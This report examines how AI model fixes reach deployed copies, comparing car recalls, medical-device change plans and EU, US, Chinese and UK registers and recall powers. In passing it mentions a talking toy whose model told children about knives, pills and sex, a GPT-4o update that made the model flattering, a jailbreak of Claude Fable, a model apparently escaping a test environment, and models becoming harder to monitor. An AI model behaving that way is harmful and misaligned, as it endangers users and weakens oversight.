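Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has more control over its cars than Tesla does. It owns all of them, so no private owner can decline an update. In this respect its fleet resembles an AI model running on its developer's own servers.

In late 2025, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Some cars stopped at first and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December, and its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), states that all of them had already received the updated software. Waymo said it had finished the updates by 17 November.

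CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, issued a 20th citation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo completed the fix.

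Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Later changes may have worked better than the original update, but that period also included the summer holidays, when there were fewer school buses to pass.

Some remote updates seem to solve the problem. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating nearly 695,000 Teslas after about 300 complaints of unexpected braking. Tesla had issued software updates early that year. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026, and NHTSA closed the case, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). The agency thought the updates had worked as intended. Owners may also have become less likely to complain, so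 the fall could overstate the improvement.

Even a closed investigation is weaker evidence of safety than a pass. NHTSA closed another inquiry in April 2026 after Tesla updated a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, but it noted that this did not mean there was no safety defect, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

A rough way to combine delivery and effectiveness is:

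share of failures prevented = share of products reached × share of failures the fix prevents in them

If a garage repair reaches 61% of cars and prevents 90% of failures in those cars, it prevents 55% of failures overall. A remote update that reaches 98.8% of cars but prevents only half of their failures prevents 49% overall, which is less than the slower garage repair. This assumes that the repaired cars were as likely to fail as the others.

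The developer of a hosted model can confirm from its own servers that an update arrived. It should then change the identifier in the safety record and mark the new version "not tested" until someone has run the current tests on it. Those tests should include the situation that caused the original fault, as NHTSA's tests did when the agency covered the camera.

### UN Regulation 156 and its software numbers

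Many countries require a government authority to approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. Software updates complicate this system because they can change a car after its approval. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, addresses this problem by tying approvals to software. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

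The regulation requires the manufacturer to have an audited system for managing updates. Before sending an update, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles should receive it and check whether it is compatible with them and whether it affects safety or anything the authority approved. The manufacturer must also tell users why the update is being made and what will change. If a remote installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

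A code called the RXSWIN, or "Regulation X software identification number", links a car's software to its approval. The X stands for the regulation's number, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to a car's approval under Regulation 79, which covers steering. If a change to that software requires a new or extended approval, the manufacturer has to issue a new number.

An inspector can read the number through a standard socket in the car. The manufacturer must keep a register that links each number to the exact software versions, with data for checking that nobody has altered the software. The manufacturer can leave the number out of the car, but then the software versions must be readable and it must declare to the authority which approvals they fall under.

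Unlike a hash, an RXSWIN can stay the same when the manufacturer corrects a small steering fault without affecting the approval. It therefore provides narrower information that matters more to an inspector, namely which approval covers the software.

An AI equivalent would need a number for each approved configuration of the whole deployed system. Giving each risk its own number would avoid unnecessary work. Suppose the developer of Heron 3, the invented model from earlier, loosened its biology classifier. The system would need a new biology number, but it could keep its cybersecurity number if tests showed no effect on cybersecurity.

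The service would return these numbers with every reply, and a register would link them to the test results and the edition of the standard. A host that ran the model at lower precision or removed a filter would need its own numbers. Customers can't plug a reader into a remote server to check the numbers, so they would need other evidence, which signed hashes from trusted hardware could provide. Some organization would also have to approve configurations, and official powers over AI models, including the power to order a recall, are less developed than those over cars.

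### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or clears many medical devices before sale. A company that retrains an AI device might need to apply again, which could take months. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

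The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to review.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the pass marks and the way users receive the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, and of how the modifications affect one another.

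Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds at least 92% of strokes and correctly clears at least 88% of healthy patients in a separate test set. The company could then release an update that finds 94% and clears 89%, but not one that finds 95% and clears only 85%, even though the second detects more strokes. To make the software detect tumours as well, the company would have to apply again, because the plan must keep the device within its intended use.

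A developer could write a similar plan for a chatbot. It might allow monthly retraining of a biology classifier, provided each new version met minimum scores for blocking dangerous requests and stayed below a maximum rate of blocking harmless ones. The plan would list the surfaces it covered and the results that would trigger a return to the old version. It would also exclude changes such as a new generation of weights or access to new tools.

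A general chatbot has no narrow intended use. A company can test stroke software on the kind of scans it will process, but a chatbot's developer can't list everything users will ask. Plans are therefore more practical for a single safeguard or a specialised product. For products that make fixed decisions, Usama and Qadir's certificates could supply some of the evidence.

Another approach is to certify a range of updates before anyone makes them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region of possible weights around the current ones in which every setting meets a chosen requirement. They write the requirement as:

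average φ ≤ δ, for every set of weights in the region

Here φ is a score where lower is better, and δ is the highest acceptable average score. In the experiments, φ is one minus accuracy, so a δ of 0.1 means at least 90% accuracy on the original task.

If a model had only two weights, currently 2.0 and −1.0, the method might certify every setting in which the first lies between 1.9 and 2.2 and the second between −1.1 and −0.9. If later training produces 2.5 and −0.95, the method moves the weights to the nearest certified point, 2.2 and −0.95. When there are several requirements, the developer can keep the weights where the certified regions overlap.

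This works regardless of the data or training method the developer uses later. In principle, a regulator could approve the region once and then accept any update inside it, at least for the certified property. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as recognising digits and small images, classifying hate speech and adapting a model to more languages.

The certificate covers only the requirement and the kind of inputs used to calculate it. It would not reveal a new type of jailbreak, and it holds with high probability, not certainty, because it is based on a finite sample. It doesn't guarantee that the updated model will learn its new task. Finding the largest safe region exactly is too hard, so the method uses simple shapes such as boxes, which can rule out some safe updates.

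### Where remote updates do not reach

A developer can't assume that a fix to its own servers covers every copy of a model:

- **Downloaded weights.** The developer can publish a corrected file and warn people about the old one, but it can't replace existing copies, and modified ones need their own fixes. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable.
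- **Models on devices.** Some phones lack the memory for a new model, and some owners turn updates off.
- **Pinned snapshots.** The developer can add a classifier straight away, but a fault in the weights usually remains until customers move or the snapshot retires.
- **Copies at hosts.** A cloud company may have to install the fix itself.

Downloaded weights are the hardest case because the developer has no list of the downloaded copies. A car manufacturer has a list of the vehicles it built and can use registration records to find many of the owners.

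A developer can plan for the other cases by requiring hosts to install urgent safeguards within a set number of hours and to confirm when they have done so. It can also make device software check for a current safety update before running the riskiest features, though people with no connection would lose those features.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

A physical product can still be easy to change if its model runs elsewhere. Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from FoloToy, sent what a child said to a remote model (OpenAI's GPT-4o by default) and spoke the reply.

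In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG tested the bear for its annual toy-safety report, *Trouble in Toyland*. Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to light a match, and discussed sexual practices in detail. Its safeguards tended to weaken as conversations went on, so a short test could have missed the worst replies.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for breaking OpenAI's policies, and FoloToy stopped selling its products and announced a safety audit. None of this required parents to return their bears. If the model had run on a chip inside the toy, bears already sold could have kept giving the same answers until someone updated or removed them.

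FoloToy put Kumma back on sale later that month, after about a week of what it described as review and testing. Reporters found that the toy's settings now offered GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking. These newer models may well have been safer, but their general tests did not use FoloToy's system prompt or cover long conversations between the bear and a small child. The bear with GPT-5.1 would therefore need its own row in the record, marked "not tested".

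An account suspension protects children from the dangerous replies, but it can also silence a toy that families have paid for. OpenAI could not correct the bear's instructions or decide how FoloToy would market it to children, so a proper fix depended on the toy company.

### A million machines and a million requests

If a company has to repair a million machines by hand and eventually repairs 70% of them, 300,000 remain faulty, possibly for as long as their owners keep them.

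Suppose a hosted model receives a million requests a day and 20% of them go to a pinned snapshot. The developer fixes the current version on the first day, so the fix reaches 800,000 requests a day. The other 200,000 still go to the faulty snapshot until the developer retires it or forces those customers to move.

The total exposure depends on time as well as on these shares. If people use each machine once a day and repairs rise steadily to 70% over 450 days, an average of 650,000 machines are faulty during that period:

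650,000 × 450 = 292.5 million uses of a faulty machine

For the hosted model, the result depends mainly on how much notice of retirement the developer has promised:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Requests to the faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer forces everyone to move on day one | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days' notice | 200,000 × 60 | 12 million |
| 180 days' notice | 200,000 × 180 | 36 million |
| 60 days' notice, with a quarter of pinned traffic at a host that keeps the version 143 days longer | 12 million + (50,000 × 143) | About 19 million |

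The hosted fix does much better in every row, partly because most customers get it at once and the old version has an end date. The 143 days match the gap Amazon planned for Claude 3 Haiku and increase exposure by 60% in this example.

The calculation treats every use as equally risky. Customers who pin versions may include hospitals and banks, so the last 20% could contain some of the most sensitive work. The developer should find out who those customers are before deciding that a small remaining share can wait.

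### The costs of updating everyone at once

A remote update can spread a fault as quickly as a fix. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the fault had affected 8.5 million machines, and many needed repair by hand. A hosted model is easier to restore. OpenAI, for example, rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. However, a rollback can't undo the replies people have already received.

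Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from a faulty version. Suppose a new version gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000. With a million requests a day, releasing it to everyone would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers on the first day, while giving it 1% of the traffic would produce about ten. Ten may be enough for monitoring to detect the fault. But if the update fixes a serious danger, 99% of requests still go to the old version during that stage, so a developer might accept less testing of a classifier that blocks weapons instructions than of a change to the model's tone.

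The old version may also disappear before anyone can examine it. Investigators can often recover a failed brake, but once a developer replaces a hosted model, the faulty system exists only if somebody has saved it. The fault may have come from a prompt, a classifier or the router rather than the weights, so before an urgent fix the developer should save the whole configuration and the relevant logs, with limits on who can read users' conversations. An investigator who has only the weights might find nothing wrong and clear a system that had been dangerous.

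Users usually can't refuse an update to a hosted model. This protects people who would ignore a recall letter, but an update can also unexpectedly change how a clinic's software summarises patients' notes. Letting people refuse has drawbacks too, as the optional part of Tesla's remedy showed. A developer could let customers postpone ordinary changes for a fixed period and impose only urgent safety fixes immediately, with a dated notice explaining what changed and why it was urgent.

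## What regulators record and can demand

A regulator has to know which versions of a model are in service and which of them meet its current requirements before it can order the developer to fix or withdraw one. Based on public evidence, no authority in the EU, the United States, China or the UK could provide this information today, although the EU comes closest.

| Authority | Main record | What the record lacks |
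|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Office | Developers' reports on their most capable models | Independent checks and continuous updates |
| California | Transparency reports published at release | A list of the versions still in service |
| New York | A register of large developers | An entry for each version |
| China's internet regulator | A public list of approved AI services | The version now running under each approval |
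| UK's AI Security Institute | Tests of selected models | Any duty on developers to take part |

### The EU's list of models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and for AI systems, the products people build with them. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, and software that uses it to rank job applicants is an AI system.

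The EU's AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk", meaning they could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers have had to notify the European Commission's AI Office of such models since August 2025, according to Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025).

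*Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. No official copy seems to be available as of early December 2026, 16 months after the duty to notify began.

Even a complete list might not identify versions. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model still counts as the same model if its developer works on it further after the main training run. One entry could therefore cover several snapshots with different safety results.

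The same problem arises with the training data summaries that developers must publish. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. It notes that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if Luna were its base model, unless the two differed significantly. An outsider who doesn't know how the models are related can't tell whether Sol requires its own summary.

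### The database of high-risk systems

The EU's database of high-risk systems covers products used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. A company has to register its product before selling it. The entry includes the product's name, an identifying reference, its purpose, the countries where it is available and its status, such as on the market, withdrawn or recalled.

A version record needs that status field. The entry also includes a declaration that the product meets the Act's requirements, and this declaration can name the technical standards the company used. But the required fields don't include the underlying model's identifier. If a developer found a fault in the fictional Heron 3, an official could not search the database for every recruitment tool that runs on that model. Some entries, including those for police and migration systems, are in a non-public section.

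The database also can't give a full picture yet, because the main duties for these products don't begin until 2 December 2027.

### What the AI Office receives about each version

The Model Reports that developers send to the AI Office under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice contain much more detail. They should describe the versions that are on the market or about to be, including differences in their safeguards and risks, and provide the system prompt. A developer that followed the Code closely would have to explain, for example, how Claude Fable differs from Claude Mythos, which shares its weights.

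Developers also draw up a separate technical file for each model version and keep it for ten years, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the file's contents, which include the model's name, version, release date and intended uses, and the computing power used in training. Developers give the file to the AI Office on request.

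With both documents from every developer, the AI Office could probably compile a list of the most capable versions on the EU market. It would still have several problems:

- Model Reports can be up to six months old, and developers don't always have to update them even then.
- The technical file records what a model is, so it doesn't establish that the version passes today's tests.
- Companies can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025. They then have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act, which makes their records harder to compare.
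- The information comes from the developers themselves.

Three civil-society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament criticised this last point in an open letter in November 2026. According to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), they argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

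In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Office could not yet use its enforcement powers at that point.

In September, the Commission declined to comment when journalists asked about specific model versions and their availability in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It may have known the answer and kept it confidential. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave stronger evidence of a gap in the Commission's knowledge in November. She said that companies had reported incidents to the Commission, but that it lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that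 the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

Responsibility for deployed systems is also divided. The AI Office supervises a product if the same company made both the product and the model, as with ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most products built on another company's model, such as a hospital's note-taking software. An official tracing one faulty model version across the EU might need records from the AI Office and up to 27 countries.

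### How a model's age changes its duties

Two versions can behave identically but be subject to different legal requirements because one came out earlier. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added to these differences. The table combines the deadlines for general-purpose models with those in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Model or product | First on the EU market | When it must comply |
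|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| General-purpose model | From 2 August 2025 | From release |
| Generative AI system that must mark its output as artificial | Before 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk system for uses such as recruitment | Before 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change to its design |
| High-risk system in a product such as a toy or medical device | Before 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change to its design |
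| Either kind of high-risk system, if meant for public authorities | Before the date that applies to it | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The first deadline lets providers avoid the duties for some older models by retiring them before it arrives. OpenAI has until 2 August 2027 to make GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, comply with the Act, but it plans to shut the model down on its own API 200 days earlier. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff, and had to comply from its first day.

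A transition period is reasonable, since developers can't easily reconstruct documents about a training run from years ago. But it means the rules apply last to the oldest models in service, which have often had the weakest safeguards. It is also uncertain how the cutoff applies to a new snapshot of an old model. If the snapshot counts as the same model, it might inherit the later deadline.

High-risk systems can stay exempt for much longer. Suppose a company starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027, and a rival starts selling an identical tool in January 2028. The rival has to meet every requirement for high-risk systems, but the first company is exempt unless it significantly changes the tool's design. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, exemption is assessed for each type and model, so new copies of the unchanged tool would presumably be exempt too.

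This gives the first company a reason to avoid improvements. Replacing the tool's old language model with a safer one might count as a significant change and bring the whole product under the Act. The company could keep the old model instead, at least until the model's developer retired it.

Some rules apply to AI versions of any age. A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers the use of such systems as well as their sale, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), so old versions are not exempt. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The simplest solution for a version record is a column for the date each version first reached the EU market, since that date determines which rules apply.

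### The EU's powers to restrict or recall a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model for testing, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or make it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission says it prefers informal talks with developers and reserves these powers for cases where talks fail.

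The AI Act defines withdrawal as stopping an AI system from reaching new customers, and recall as taking back or disabling copies that customers already have. For a hosted model, both could take equally little work. A developer could withdraw Heron 3 by refusing new customers and recall it by switching off everyone's access. Neither measure would remove weights that people had already downloaded.

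An effective order would have to name every snapshot of Heron 3 and every surface that offers it, since a cloud host might otherwise keep offering the model under another name.

The Commission had used only the mildest of these powers by late November. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the Commission can test the model itself.

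On 11 September, after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, a Commission spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously linked a possible recall to particular incidents in public.

No recall followed. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents had occurred, which affected Europe and which models had caused them. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk describes.

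It is still unclear whether the Act applies to the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some experts think it doesn't apply, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official disagreed, at least for cases where a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission's powers would have a gap where developers use their newest models internally.

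The Commission is also still developing its ability to run its own tests. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May 2026 the Commission had no direct access to the most advanced models and had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to it. OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission can now demand access, but it needs staff and computers to make much use of that right. By September it was building secure test environments, etailment reports.

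### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 creates a record of releases by requiring transparency reports for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each report must give the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

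An official could collect these reports from developers' websites and list the models released since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The list would have no retirement dates, because the law does not require developers to report them. It would also omit earlier models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, unless the developer had substantially modified them since.

The state receives some information that the public does not. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

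California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because the state has no safety test of its own that a model must pass, a developer complies largely by following its own framework, and two models with very different refusal rates could both meet the state's requirements.

Another California measure, AB 1405, provides for a register of AI auditors. The register would help a hospital check who had audited a product, but it lists auditors, not models.

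Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which could provide some of the independent checking that SB 53 lacks. An auditor with access to a developer's servers could compare the models in service with the developer's test results and list any without a current pass. But an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its written procedures, as in Anthropic's yearly outside review, could give a favourable report even if an old version would fail today's tests.

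New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The register lists the companies the state supervises and whom to contact at each. The Act also requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither the register nor the set of incident reports is an inventory of model versions, because a model with no reported incidents can stay in service for years without appearing in either.

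### Federal agreements and one compulsory order

The US government tests AI models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, handles. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024, covering major models before and after release. CAISI can learn a lot about the versions it receives, but it has no general right to demand versions that developers haven't shared.

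On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It does not create a public list of models.

The government can still act quickly against a particular model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on both. Anthropic had to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those it employed, and switched the models off for every customer. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the suspension covered Claude.ai, the API and other companies' platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock.

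On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In effect, the government had used trade law to recall the models temporarily.

The government restricted two well-known Anthropic models because a partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). The government didn't need a register to restrict these two models, but a register would have helped it judge whether they were the right ones to restrict.

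Anthropic's reply doesn't settle the matter, because a jailbreak is more dangerous on a more capable model. But the government published no comparison of Fable with other models, so outsiders could not judge whether it treated the models consistently. NDTV Profit reports that neither side explained what technical changes had secured the release. Outsiders therefore could not check a later version of Fable against the same requirement.

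### China's register of generative AI services

China has the largest official list. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and pass a safety assessment. The CAC counted 611 filed services by 1 November 2025, about twice the 302 at the end of 2024. Local authorities had separately registered 306 apps or features, typically ones that run on a model someone else has already filed.

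A filing includes the company's safety assessment, information about its training data, its terms of service, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Unlike California, China sets pass marks for its tests:

- At least 90% of a sample of the service's answers must be acceptable.
- The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of the questions it is supposed to answer.

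The last test is useful because a company could otherwise pass by refusing almost everything. But these marks measure something different from what Anthropic or OpenAI means by safety. The risks they cover include discrimination and leaks of personal data, but the first category is content that violates "core socialist values", so a model could fail by accurately answering a question about Chinese politics.

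Products must display the filed model's name and filing number, either prominently or on a details page. Users can look up the number in the CAC's list, which gives the company, the model's name, its location and the filing date. No Western authority gives users a comparable way to link a chatbot to an official entry.

The number doesn't identify a specific version of the model. China's technical standard calls for a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update, but the public list has no version history. A company that replaced its model several times could keep showing the same number, and users couldn't tell which version the assessment covered. The list also doesn't show which edition of the standard each service met, although a new national standard replaced the earlier technical document in November 2025.

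China separately requires companies to register certain algorithms. They must report changes to the registered details within 10 working days and cancel the entry within 20 working days of ending the service. Most model lists outside China have no equivalent deadline for removing discontinued models.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether advanced models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether they can act dangerously on their own. It also tries to break their safeguards. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release.

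The Institute sometimes gets more access to AI models than regulators with stronger legal powers. In May 2026 it was the only public body in Europe to have tested Mythos directly, according to The Decoder, while the European Commission was still in talks with Anthropic.

The Institute chooses which models to test and does not keep tracking them until they retire, so its results are not a register of deployed versions. It may also test a configuration that customers cannot use, as it did when it examined GPT-6 Astra with the cybersecurity classifiers off. The UK has no legal safety standard against which to check a deployed frontier model. The Institute can advise a developer to delay a release but cannot order a delay.

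### Proposals for national model registries

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a register of its most capable models. Developers would register each model before deploying it and describe its size, training data, computing power, security, test results and monitoring. They would confirm or update each entry twice a year. Governments would fine companies that failed to comply and require business customers to check that the models they use are on the register.

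McKernon and colleagues point out that governments already keep registers of drugs, chemicals, nuclear materials and medical devices, and that the US medical device database records individual models and versions. They argue that a government can't enforce rules on AI models, or decide which rules it needs, without knowing which models exist.

The US briefly had a weaker form of this. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

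Developers worry that a register would expose trade secrets, and some technical details could help others build dangerous models. McKernon and colleagues reply that governments should ask for as little as possible and keep sensitive entries confidential. The objection is much weaker for a register of versions, because identifiers, release dates and retirement dates are mostly public already, and a regulator could keep safeguard details in a closed section.

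Frequent reports take up staff time at companies and in government. The proposal would reduce this by letting developers group models into families and maintain details only for the most capable ones. This suits tracking what AI can do, but it works badly for finding versions that fall short of current safety standards, because the weakest safeguards may belong to an older model that is no longer the most capable in its family.

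The proposal's starting point creates a similar problem. McKernon and colleagues would include only models more capable than those already deployed in September 2024, to spare developers extra work. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would be exempt, even though customers could still call them in November 2026.

Including everything in the register would take the largest developers a modest amount of work. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 50 text models on their own APIs in November 2026. If each were available on five platforms, the register would need about 250 rows for them. Developers could fill in most of these automatically from their own model lists. Safety testing is expensive, but a register would not itself require it.

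Updating entries twice a year is too slow for current products. The 7 October version of GPT-6 Luna lasted 22 days in ChatGPT, so it could have been added and removed between two updates. A better rule would require a new entry whenever a version became available on a surface or stopped being available there. A regulator could also check each developer's public model list daily and ask about any difference from the register. The daily check would not cover chat apps, which rarely disclose their snapshots, so developers would have to report those snapshots themselves.

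A developer might leave a model off the register to avoid attention. McKernon and colleagues would discourage this by fining developers a percentage of turnover and requiring customers to check the register. The customer checks could work well, since an unregistered model would lose business customers. But their register would impose no safety standard, because they consider AI testing too immature for one. A clinic might assume that a registered model was safe, so each entry would need a clear status such as "not tested" or "passed only an earlier edition".

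Some developers also see a register as a first step towards licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that this is the purpose, but they list licensing, mandatory audits and compulsory off-switches among the policies a register could later support, so developers have some reason for concern. Lawmakers could address this concern by limiting what officials may do with the register and requiring a new law for anything more.
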